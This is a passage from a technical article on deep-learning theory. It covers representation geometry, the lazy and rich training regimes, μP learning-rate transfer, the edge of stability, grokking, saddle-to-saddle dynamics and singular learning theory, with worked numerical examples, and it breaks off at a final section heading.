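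A sparse autoencoder can split a curve into many short pieces and obscure what they have in common. In one of Goodfire's examples, a curve in a language model arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". The autoencoder split it into 23 features with automatic labels such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'", none of which mentioned rhyme. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* still treats dictionaries as a useful starting point for finding manifolds, but adds that researchers must also work out how the network computes with them.

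### Mixtures and simplexes

Many concepts have no natural order that a curve could follow. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. The model processes each image as a set of small patches. Starting from the standard linear picture, they built a dictionary of 32,000 directions. Some had unexpected roles, such as responding everywhere in an image except on a particular object.

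Other findings did not fit the linear picture well. The directions clustered more than nearly perpendicular ones would, and the patches of a single image formed a connected, low-dimensional set even after the team removed position information. Fel and colleagues therefore propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, in which each patch's representation is a sum of mixtures. For a patch of fur, the sum might include a mixture of animals that is mostly "rabbit", a mixture of colours that is mostly "brown" and a mixture of textures that is mostly "fluffy".

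The idea follows from how attention works. A head takes a weighted average of value vectors, so its output lies within the shape whose corners are those vectors. Three values give a triangle, and two give a line segment. If one head mixes three animals and another mixes two colours in a separate dimension, the sums of their outputs fill a prism. The prism is bounded, unlike a direction, so pushing activations too far towards "rabbit" would take them outside the region the network normally uses. The triangles that hold belief states also have this form. The evidence from DINOv2 is suggestive, but a connected, low-dimensional set could have other shapes, and feedforward layers can bend whatever attention produces.

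Classifiers trained for long enough tend towards a more regular shape. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, summarises this effect, known as neural collapse. Late in training, the average activations of the K classes, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. They form a regular simplex, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors have length 1 and every pair has cosine similarity c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Since they are measured from their centre, the sum is zero, so

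c = −1/(K − 1)

For three classes this is −0.5, an angle of 120°, and for a thousand it is about −0.001, or almost perpendicular. In a perfect simplex, the cat class is exactly as far from the dog class as from the lorry class. The labels alone don't favour any other arrangement, because they record only whether two images belong to the same class.

### Do different networks arrive at the same geometry?

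In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. According to Yadav's summary of their evidence, as vision and language models get larger, they measure the distances between data points in more similar ways.

Two networks may have different numbers of dimensions, and their axes don't correspond, so researchers compare relations between items instead of the vectors themselves. One local measure uses captioned photographs. Researchers find the ten nearest neighbours of each photograph in a vision model and of its caption in a language model, then count how many match. If four of the ten match, the score is 0.4. With a thousand items, chance would give about 0.01. Global measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items. The two kinds of measure can give different results. For example,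 bending a straight row of points into a horseshoe leaves each point's nearest neighbours the same but brings the two ends close together.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that networks' width and depth can make such scores misleading. Width affects the score that unrelated representations get by chance. Depth matters because researchers often report the best match between any layer of one network and any layer of the other. For networks with 30 and 40 layers, this is the best of 1,200 scores, which will be high partly by luck. When the paper corrects for both effects, the evidence for global convergence largely disappears, but the agreement between local neighbourhoods remains significant. The paper calls the weaker claim of local agreement the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

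How much alignment remains also depends on how agreement is defined. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares 204 pairs of models and requires the sizes of distances or similarities to match, as well as the pattern of connections between items. With a loose tolerance, both local and global alignment kept roughly 84% of their strength. As the tolerance tightened, both weakened, and significant global alignment became rarer than significant local alignment. Models may therefore have fairly similar patterns of connections between items even when the sizes of the distances or similarities differ.

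Nobody has yet explained why neighbourhoods should converge when the overall geometry does not. Karkada and colleagues' theory suggests why language models might represent months or years in similar ways, since they learn from similar word statistics. But the theory covers words that share a single continuous quantity, such as time or place, and a photograph and its caption share much more than that.

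## Can equations predict what training builds?

The circles, curves and belief states inside trained networks form during training, so an equation for training might predict them before anyone looks inside a network. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of training is emerging, and gave five lines of evidence. Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. Networks become simpler to describe as their size goes to infinity. Some overall measurements, such as the loss, follow simple laws. Theorists can separate the effects of settings such as the learning rate from the rest of training. Networks with different designs and data often end up alike.

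Their programme, learning mechanics, aims to predict coarse quantities such as the loss accurately on average, without worst-case guarantees. Simon and colleagues expect it to break down in many small or handcrafted networks, and accept that it is too low-level to determine what a network's features mean. In an interview with Imbue, a company that supported the research, Kunin said the paper is not a comprehensive review of deep learning theory. Several of its 14 authors helped produce the results it cites, so how well those results hold up matters more than the paper's optimism.

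### A network with an exact solution

The simplest results concern deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearity. These networks learn differently from a single layer because training adjusts each layer separately.

The smallest example has one input x, one hidden neuron and one output. The first weight is u and the second is v, so the output is uvx. Suppose the right answer is always sx, and write a for the product uv. With the loss ½(s − a)² and very small steps, gradient descent gives

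τ du/dt = v(s − a)
τ dv/dt = u(s − a)

where τ is 1/η updates, or 1,000 updates at a learning rate of 0.001. By the product rule, a changes at a rate of (u² + v²)(s − a)/τ. If the two weights start equal they stay equal, so u² and v² both equal a, and

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, and slow at the end because s − a is small. In between, a rises steeply. Integrating gives the time needed to get from a₀ to a:

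t = (τ/2s) × ln[a(s − a₀) / (a₀(s − a))]

The time to reach half strength, a = s/2, is (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1). With a₀ = 0.01, a task with s = 3 takes τ × ln(299)/6, or about 0.95τ, and one with s = 1 takes τ × ln(99)/2, or about 2.30τ. At a learning rate of 0.001, that is about 950 and 2,300 updates. When the stronger task is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 6% of its final strength. Depth causes this ordering. In a single layer, the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and both tasks would reach half strength after about 0.69τ.

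Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a larger linear network can learn many such components in parallel. These come from the correlations between inputs and correct answers. In data about living things, the strongest component might separate plants from animals, and a weaker one might separate birds from fish. Each component follows its own copy of the equation if the inputs are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance, and if the starting weights line up with the components.

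Saxe and colleagues tested the formula on 32 items with 1,000 attributes each, generated from a branching tree. It matched linear networks reasonably well when they started from small random weights, even though such weights don't satisfy the alignment condition. It also roughly matched networks with the tanh nonlinearity, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this match probably depends on the task. Learning starts slowly because the weights begin near a saddle at zero, where the loss is flat to first order but falls in some directions.

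### What training remembers

The two equations for u and v also imply that u² − v² never changes, because both squares grow at the same rate. If s is 2, one network might finish with both weights at about 1.41, and another with u at 2 and v at 1. Both compute the same function, but their weights differ because they started with different values of u² − v².

This trace persists and depends on history, which meets two of the three conditions for sustained organisation, but it doesn't recover from disturbances. If someone changes u and v, further training brings their product back to 2 but does not restore the old balance between them. The product does recover, but it does not depend on history. Simon and colleagues report that similar conserved quantities exist in nonlinear networks, for instance where ReLU allows one layer's weights to grow and the next layer's to shrink without affecting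 the output. Training on random batches breaks these conservation laws slightly, in predictable ways.

The balance between layers also affects how the network learns. If c stands for u² − v², the equation for the product becomes

τ da/dt = √(c² + 4a²) × (s − a)

When c is 0, this gives the S-shaped curve again. When c is 10, the square root stays close to 10, and both tasks follow exponential curves, reaching half strength after about 0.07τ. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives exact solutions for larger linear networks, covering both extremes and the range between them.

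With c at 10 and s at 3, the first weight, u, moves only from 3.16 to 3.29 during training. The hidden activation is u times the input, so it changes by 4% while the output grows 300-fold. Nearly all the learning happens in the second weight. This is lazy training, in which a network learns its task with almost no change to its internal representation.

### The linearised network

If a network's weights hardly move, a straight-line approximation can replace it. Write θ for the list of all its weights, θ₀ for their starting values, and g(x) for the slopes of the output with respect to each weight at the start. Then

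f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀)

This is linear in the weights, although it can still be a complicated function of the input. Suppose gradient descent takes one step on an example x′ whose right answer is y, with half the squared error as the loss. The weights move by η(y − f(x′)) times g(x′), so the output for any other input x changes by

η × K(x, x′) × (y − f(x′)), where K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′)

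Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named K the neural tangent kernel in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. K measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output for another.

The small network that computes the distance between two numbers shows how this works. Before its repair, its output weights were 0.5 and 1. For the inputs 3 and 1 only the first hidden neuron is active. The slopes are 2 for its output weight and 1.5 and 0.5 for its input weights. For the inputs 4 and 1 they are 3, 2 and 0.5. The kernel between the two examples is therefore

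2 × 3 + 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 9.25

The kernel of the first example with itself is 6.5. Its kernel with the swapped inputs, 1 and 3, is zero because those inputs activate the other neuron. With a learning rate of 0.01 and an error of 1, a step on the first example raises its output by about 0.065 and the output for 4 and 1 by about 0.093, but does not change the output for 1 and 3.

If K stays fixed, training follows a linear equation that can be solved. The errors on the training examples split into patterns, and each pattern shrinks exponentially at its own constant rate. Jacot and colleagues proved that K stays fixed as the layers become infinitely wide, given a suitable scaling of the weights.

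The reason is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a layer has n neurons, all weights start at a size of about 1, and the output is the neurons' sum divided by √n. The slope for each weight is then about 1/√n. If n weights each move by 1/√n in a helpful direction, the output changes by

n × (1/√n) × (1/√n) = 1

With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by only about 0.01, so each hidden activation barely changes. K is an average over all the neurons, so it barely changes either.

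Simon and colleagues report that, for networks in this regime, theory accurately predicts average performance on new examples. They also cite evidence that language models are close to this regime during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a task. But a network whose representations never change cannot develop a belief state or a circle of months unless its random starting weights already contained it.

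Lazy training can make image recognisers much less accurate. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) trained two standard network designs on small photographs in ten categories. Normal training gave 91.0% and 89.7% accuracy on new images, but linearised versions reached only 56.7% and 61.7%. Fixed representations can't fully explain the gap, since simpler methods with fixed features scored above 82%. The linearised networks also failed to fit their training images, which Chizat and colleagues attributed to poor conditioning, meaning that some patterns of error shrink extremely slowly.

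### How scaling makes features move

Chizat and colleagues showed that the scale of a network's output, rather than great width, makes it lazy. If the output is multiplied by a large number α, the weights need to move only about 1/α as far to produce the same change in output, so the straight-line approximation stays accurate.

The calculation for a wide layer changes if the output is the neurons' sum divided by n instead of √n. Each slope is then about 1/n, so moving n weights by 1/√n each would change the output by only about 1/√n. To change the output by about 1, every weight has to move by about 1, however wide the layer is, so the hidden activations change substantially. Theorists call this rich training. The learning rate must grow with width to allow it.

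Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment that produces both regimes with the same setup. A "student" network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" with three. When they multiplied the student's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved. Success at a task therefore doesn't show that a network has found the structure behind it.

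### A layer as a moving distribution

In rich training every neuron moves, so tracking each one is impractical in a large layer. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018) instead tracked how the neurons' weights are distributed. Their network's output is the average of its neurons' outputs. Each neuron has a short list of weights, θ, which is a point in the space of possible weights. An average doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, so the network's output depends only on how these points are distributed. As the number of neurons grows, the distribution approaches a smooth density ρ(θ), which describes how likely a randomly chosen neuron is to have weights near θ.

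Training moves this density according to

∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ∇Ψ)
Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + the average of U(θ, θ′) over all neurons θ′

up to a factor that sets the speed. V is low for a neuron whose output tends to agree with the right answer, and U is high for two neurons whose outputs are similar. Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, towards useful weights and away from weights that duplicate what others already do. The first line keeps count of the neurons, so that any that leave one region arrive in the next.

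As a function of the neuron density ρ, the loss is bowl-shaped, with no false minima. Training may still get stuck, though, because neurons can only move continuously, which limits how ρ can change. Mei and colleagues proved that training converges to the minimum of a slightly modified loss if the updates include random noise and a pull towards small weights.

In one training run used to test the equation, 800 neurons learned to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions. Both clouds had the same centre, but one was nine times as wide. By symmetry, only the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors mattered, and a histogram of those lengths closely matched the equation's solution throughout training.

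This partly answers Lillicrap and Kording's doubt that neurons resemble the interchangeable atoms of a gas. Two hidden neurons can swap weights without affecting the output, and the density still shows how many neurons have specialised in each way. However, the data were extremely simple, and the theory assumes two layers and examples that never repeat. *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) connects this theory to lazy training by including the output scale α in the same equation.

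### Tuning a large model on a small one

Rich training also has a practical use in choosing learning rates for large models. Companies can't afford to train a huge model many times to find the best rate, and the best rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best rate for one image recogniser shifted roughly tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192.

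A neuron receives n activations of size about 1 through random starting weights of size about 1/√n. Positive and negative products largely cancel, so their sum is about 1 at any width. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, mostly in directions that match the inputs, so the changes add up and the sum shifts by about nη. At a learning rate of 0.001, that shift is 0.13 for a width of 128 but 8.2 for a width of 8,192, so a single step changes the wide layer's sums by about eight times their original size. Dividing the learning rate by the width keeps the shift the same at every width.

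Maximal update parameterisation, or μP, is a set of such rules for each layer's starting weights and learning rate. It makes each layer's updates as large as possible without letting them diverge as the width grows. With these rules, the learning rate that worked best at a width of 128 also worked best at 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* tuned a model with 40 million parameters, copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion, and beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. Tuning took 7% as much compute as the main training run. Simon, in the Imbue interview, compares the method to testing a small model of a bridge, which is informative only if the builders know how forces change with size.

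*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2025) proves that in linear networks the best learning rate approaches a fixed, non-zero value as width increases. But in language models, μP seems to work for a different reason than the theory gives. The theory assumes that updates line up with a layer's inputs much better than the existing weights do, by a factor that grows as the square root of the width. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) measured this factor while training LLaMA models and found that it soon fell to about 1 at every width.

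For the rest of training, weight decay kept the updates comparable. Weight decay shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each step. This shrinkage eventually balances the growth from updates, and each update then changes the weights by a fraction proportional to

√(learning rate × decay strength)

If a network becomes four times as wide, μP divides the learning rate by four, which halves this fraction. Engineers can cancel the effect by multiplying the decay strength by four. This version is the one that transfers well, although it contradicts μP's scaling. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP mainly acts like a warm-up, a period of smaller steps at the start of training, and that a modified warm-up schedule can largely replace it.

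Here a formula made a useful prediction, though its explanation was mostly wrong. The prediction is also incomplete, because training length matters as well as width. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), longer runs need smaller learning rates even under μP. The paper's cube-root rule, found by experiment, implies that a run eight times as long should use half the learning rate.

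### The edge of stability

The learning rate also controls the shape of the region where training ends up. Near a minimum, the loss in one direction looks like ½hx², where h is the curvature. One step of gradient descent turns x into

x − ηhx = (1 − ηh)x

This shrinks x only if h is less than 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps across the minimum but lands closer to it. At 210, the factor is −1.1, and x grows 2.6-fold in ten steps.

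Simon and colleagues describe experiments by Jeremy Cohen, one of their co-authors, and others in which several networks learned to classify photographs, using the full data set for every update. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature in any direction, rose steadily until it reached the limit of 2/η, then hovered there or just above while training continued, a behavior called the edge of stability.

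Training doesn't diverge there because the loss isn't exactly a parabola. Suppose a second weight, y, sets the curvature, and that the loss is

½yx² − ry

where r is a small constant that pushes y upwards. The slope with respect to y is ½x² − r. Once y passes 2/η, x starts to swing from side to side with growing size. Since x² is positive on both sides, the swings push y down until it falls below the limit. The swings then die away and y begins to rise again. The sharpness thus recovers from disturbances, much as a thermostat restores a temperature, though its resting value depends on the learning rate and not on the network's history.

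Central flows describe this regime without following each swing. For y to stay at the limit on average, the mean of x² must be 2r. If r is 0.02, a typical swing is 0.2. Averaging over the oscillations in a full network in the same way gives a smooth path, equivalent to ordinary gradient descent with an added penalty on curvature. Simon and colleagues report that these paths closely match the trajectories of realistic networks under several optimisers.

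The match holds for training that uses the full data set at every step. Large language models train on a small batch at a time, and researchers have extended the analysis to random batches only in special cases. The theory also gives a better explanation of why the sharpness stops rising than of why it rises. Researchers have proved that it rises in deep linear networks, but nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic ones.

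### What is still out of reach for language models

The best-known law about language models, found by measurement, is that an architecture's loss falls as a power of its size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation. Engineers can fit the exponents on small models and extrapolate to larger ones, but no theory reliably predicts them in advance. Small differences in an exponent matter a great deal, because ten times as much computation cuts the loss by 11% if the exponent is 0.05 and by 21% if it is 0.1.

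Another empirical law is that, after training, a network's first-layer weights tend to amplify the input directions that most affect its output. The law often predicts the most amplified directions very accurately, but theorists have only partly explained it. Applying it requires knowing how the trained network's output changes with its input, so it can't be used to predict the weights before training.

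Deep linear networks train nonlinearly, as real networks do, but can compute only linear functions. Linearised networks can compute nonlinear functions, but their features don't change during training. Researchers have solved a few models that combine nonlinear functions with changing features, such as networks that learn modular arithmetic, but the solutions don't share a general method. No theory fully explains why Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent.

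Much of the programme rests on what Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis, the idea that real networks are rough approximations to infinitely large ones. The hypothesis would be false if finite size gave networks some general benefit that they couldn't get any other way. Nobody has yet proved it or stated it precisely.

Natural text is a further obstacle because the solvable cases assume data with a simple known structure, such as uncorrelated inputs or symmetric clouds of points. Karkada and colleagues' derivation of the circle of months makes a prediction from real text, but only for word embeddings. To predict which features a transformer will develop, a theory would need to specify which statistics of the training text matter and at what stage.

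A theory that predicts what training builds would also need a definition of a feature. Simon and colleagues list this among ten problems they expect a theory of training to solve within a decade. They say everyone accepts only one requirement, that learning a feature must change the activations for a given input from their starting values. Random drift in the weights would also change them, so this requirement is not enough to define a feature.

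## Why does structure sometimes appear suddenly during training?

Some features take a very long time to appear and then seem to arrive all at once. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the best-known case, in which a small transformer learned division in clock arithmetic, where numbers wrap round after a fixed total (97 here), as hours do after 12. The network was trained on half of the division table, with an arbitrary symbol for each number, and had to fill in the rest. It memorised the training half in under 1,000 updates. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 updates, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

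They named this delayed generalisation grokking. The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network saw during training. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, each 1% cut in the training data added 40–50% to the median delay when the network had about 25–30% of the table. Five such cuts would make the delay five to eight times as long. For some tables, the network did not generalise within the time allowed. With the rule x³ + xy² + y, it failed on new entries even after training on 95% of the table.

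### The algorithm behind the jump

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition on a clock with 113 numbers, where 100 + 30 makes 17. The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113 and put the number a at the angle wa. The network then uses school trigonometry to get the angle of the sum:

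cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A matching formula gives the sine. From these two values the network computes a score for every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is highest when c is the right answer. As on the circle of weekdays, the sum wraps around automatically. This network adds by rotating, whereas Llama 3.1 8B adds months as ordinary numbers even though it represents them on a circle.

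With only one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. For k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network therefore uses five frequencies, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score only 1.4. When Nanda and colleagues deleted every wave from the output except those the algorithm needs, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting any one of the five frequencies made the loss much worse.

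Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network using two measures. Restricted loss keeps only the five frequencies in the output, so it measures how well the rotation algorithm works on its own. Excluded loss removes those frequencies, so it measures how well the network does on its training examples without the rotation algorithm.

For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), the network memorised the data and did not use the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, the test loss stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, which means the network was gradually switching from memorisation to rotation. The test loss plunged only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, thousands of epochs after the new structure began to form, while weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution.

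This explains the jump, but Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when it would come. Both measures require the five frequencies, which the researchers knew only from the finished network. Other networks may also solve the task differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a qualitatively different mechanism for the same sums.

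### A delay with nothing to discover

A long delay before generalization is not by itself evidence that a network is building internal structure. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) found grokking in linear regression, which has no hidden layers, and *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) proved that it happens there.

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 weights and 100 training examples. The examples constrain the weights in at most 100 directions. Movement in the other 900 directions doesn't affect the training error, so the random starting values there stay almost untouched and spoil the answers to new questions. Only weight decay removes them. If η is the learning rate and γ the strength of the decay, each update multiplies them by

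1 − ηγ

With η = 1 and γ = 0.0001, their contribution to the squared test error takes about 23,000 updates to fall to 1% of its starting value. With γ ten times smaller, it takes about 230,000. The theorem gives the same inverse relation between γ and the delay, and the delays that Xu and colleagues measured followed it closely.

In the simplest case, the right answer is zero for every input, so the linear model has no pattern to learn. It still groks, as does a two-layer ReLU network trained on the same task. The linear model's test error falls steadily throughout training. The drop looks sudden partly because plots of grokking commonly use a logarithmic time axis, which compresses the end of a slow decline. The main evidence that Nanda and colleagues' network formed new structure is the circuit they found in it, and the delay before the network generalized adds little to that evidence.

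Weight decay can't fully explain grokking either. Nanda and colleagues' networks never grokked without weight decay or some other regularisation, but the million-update run by Power and colleagues used none. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic-style tasks where it had seemed most natural. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a plateau, slow learning of the real pattern and slow fading of irrelevant leftovers, and derives approximate formulas for how long each lasts.

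Researchers now make some predictions before running the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses measured learning times to predict which model sizes will grok. It extrapolates from those times that consistent grokking should stop at a clock of about 168 numbers. In tests on larger clocks, the range of model sizes that grokked reliably did shrink, and with 193, 197 or 199 numbers, no size showed a delay in all ten of its runs.

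### Why small weights make training pause

The training loss can also fall suddenly, in steps separated by long plateaus. The exact solution for deep linear networks produces such steps when the starting weights are small, because training begins near a saddle. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why plateaus recur during training in a much wider range of networks.

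Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has been trained until it can do no better, and a second neuron is then added with all its weights at zero. In most standard designs, the slope of the loss is still zero for every weight, so gradient descent doesn't change the larger network, even though it could do better by using the new neuron. The best solution for a small network is thus usually a saddle for a bigger one. Zhang and colleagues show that the same holds for convolutional kernels (the small pattern detectors in image networks) and for attention heads.

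Natural routes also connect one saddle to the next. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical and act as a single neuron. A network with hundreds of neurons can therefore behave like a network with two for a long time during training.

What keeps training near these routes is a difference in speed. In a linear network close to a saddle, a component of strength s grows in proportion to e^(st). If everything starts at a small size ε, then by the time the strongest component reaches a size of about 1, the next one has only reached about

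ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

If two components have strengths of 3 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the weaker one is only about 0.01 when the stronger one reaches 1. If they start at a millionth, it is about 0.0001. Smaller starting weights make the steps longer and more distinct, and components of equal strength are learned at the same time. In networks with squared activations, and in a simplified form of attention, some neurons or heads get a slight head start from their random starting weights rather than from differences in strength.

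The saddles and the routes have been proved to exist, but the argument that training follows them is partly heuristic. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody had proved that this pattern holds for all of training, especially in deeper networks. The first escape is better understood. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) prove in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that its timing depends on how many layers start small, and that the total depth changes only a constant factor. The escape time grows as log(1/ε) with two small layers, 1/ε with three and 1/ε² with four. For ε = 0.01, these are 4.6, 100 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

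Their result also limits the idea that networks learn one feature at a time. A network with a single output learns several features of the target together as it leaves the first saddle, in proportions that the data and the target fix in advance. The proof requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) shows that in deep ReLU networks, one component dominates each of the deeper layers along the best escape route. In layer 16, for example, this component is at least twice as large as any other.

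### Predicting the order of arrival

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) turns this picture into a procedure that predicts the steps. The procedure treats each neuron in a two-layer network as either dormant or active, and all neurons start dormant.

A dormant neuron is too small to affect the network's output. Its utility is the average product of its output and the error left by the active neurons. Training quickly turns the neuron towards the direction with the most utility, while its size grows slowly. The first neuron to reach a size of about 1 becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. This leaves a smaller error for the remaining dormant neurons, and the cycle repeats. The procedure gives the order, timing and size of the drops in loss.

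Kunin and colleagues applied the theory to clock addition in a network with squared activations. They encoded each number as a shifted copy of a fixed wave pattern, which let them set the strength of each frequency. With 20 numbers and frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5, the network learned the strongest first and the weakest last, as predicted. The estimated wait before the network learns a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes the wait eight times as long.

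That predicts which features appear and when, but it doesn't explain why Nanda and colleagues' network learned the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When each number has its own symbol, every frequency is equally strong in the input, so strength doesn't determine which ones the network learns first.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies what breaks such ties. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. These frequencies compete, and the one that wins usually starts large, with its input and output waves already nearly aligned. A small lead is enough because growth speeds up with size. In a simplified version where a component of size a grows at the rate a², one that starts at 0.010 reaches 1 at time 99. One that starts at 0.009 has reached only 0.083 by then, so a lead of 11% has grown to a factor of 12.

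He and colleagues proved results of this kind for the early part of training, with squared activations and small starting weights. Their account of grokking is based on observation. It has three stages, as does Nanda and colleagues' account, but the weights in He and colleagues' ReLU network were still growing when the test loss fell sharply, while those in Nanda and colleagues' earlier transformer were shrinking.

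The theory of alternating gradient flows covers only two-layer networks. Kunin and colleagues have proved that it matches gradient descent for just one very simple kind of two-layer network, in the limit where the starting weights approach zero. They also note that real loss curves often have no visible steps. A smooth curve could still be the sum of a great many small steps.

### Singular learning theory

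All of these accounts follow the path that the weights take during training. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory instead compares the settings where the weights might end up. It concerns a Bayesian learner, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and updates all the probabilities as data arrive, so there is no path to follow.

The theory starts from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. In the two-weight network whose output is uvx, every pair with uv = 2 does the same job. These pairs form a curve, and moving along it costs nothing. To measure this freedom, take all the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

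ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum with d weights has λ = d/2, so two weights would give 1. For uv = 2 it is only ½, because just one direction matters. If the loss in a single direction rises as the fourth power of the distance, so that the bottom is unusually flat, λ is ¼. A low λ means that a large volume of settings does nearly as well as the best one, and in this sense λ measures how complex the solution effectively is.

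Suppose the possible settings fall into a few regions, or phases. With n examples, the free energy of a phase is approximately

F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the lowest average loss in that phase and the logarithm is natural. The learner's probability for a phase is proportional to e^(−F), so the phase with the lowest F wins. Let one phase be simple, with L = 0.50 and λ = 2, and another more accurate but more complex, with L = 0.49 and λ = 10.

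| Examples | F, simple phase | F, accurate phase |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 + 13.8 = 513.8 | 490 + 69.1 = 559.1 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 + 18.4 = 5,018.4 | 4,900 + 92.1 = 4,992.1 |

The simple phase is more probable with 1,000 examples, and the accurate one with 10,000. They are equally probable near 7,100, and the change is abrupt because the probabilities depend exponentially on F. At 6,700 examples the odds are about 32 to 1 for the simple phase, and at 7,500 they are about 37 to 1 against it. The formula leaves out smaller terms, which would shift these odds. A smooth increase in data can therefore produce a sudden change of solution without a saddle.

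### Measuring the learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large transformer, but Lau and colleagues proposed a way to estimate it in 2023. A program starts from the trained weights and wanders randomly among nearby settings, with a pull towards low loss. The estimate is

(n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the trained weights)

The estimate is low when the parameters can move in many directions with little increase in loss. Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory.

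Hoogland and colleagues (2024) used such estimates to follow a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters through training. The loss curve looked fairly smooth, but the estimated λ rose, levelled off and changed direction, and the researchers used those turning points to divide training into five stages. In the first stage, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which, and in the second it learned longer common phrases. In the third, some attention heads began to attend to the previous token. In the fourth, the model formed induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. The researchers identified no comparable change in the fifth. In a follow-up, Wang and colleagues estimated λ for individual attention heads, and the way it changed during training helped to distinguish heads with different functions.

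Work on larger models has tested whether λ measures complexity more than whether models develop in stages. In 2025, Urdshals and colleagues found that estimates of λ for the Pythia family of language models were closely correlated with how far they could compress the models. This supports reading λ as a measure of complexity, but doesn't show that large models develop in stages.

### Does a theorem about Bayesian learners apply to gradient descent?

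Gradient descent updates one setting of the weights on a fixed dataset, whereas the formula describes a learner that weighs all settings at once as the number of examples, n, grows. Treating training time as a growing n is therefore an analogy. Estimating λ during training also goes beyond the theory, because the theory defines λ at a minimum and a half-trained network is rarely at one.

The analogy does hold in one small case, the toy model of superposition, which can arrange its features as the corners of regular polygons. Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the same polygons determined both the sudden changes in a Bayesian learner as data increased and the plateaus of gradient descent during training. Both learners tended to move from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity.

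Grokking is harder to explain with the free energy formula. The memorised and rotation-based solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly. If rotation is also the simpler of the two, as its five frequencies suggest, its free energy is lower for every n, and a Bayesian learner should never have favoured memorisation. The language model raises a similar difficulty, because the loss and λ both fell in the third stage, though λ fell only slightly, and yet the model went through the earlier phase first. In both cases the formula explains why the model reaches the later solution but not why it takes so long to get there. The delay has to come from the course of training, through saddles, competing growth rates or slow weight decay.

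### Symmetry and gradient noise

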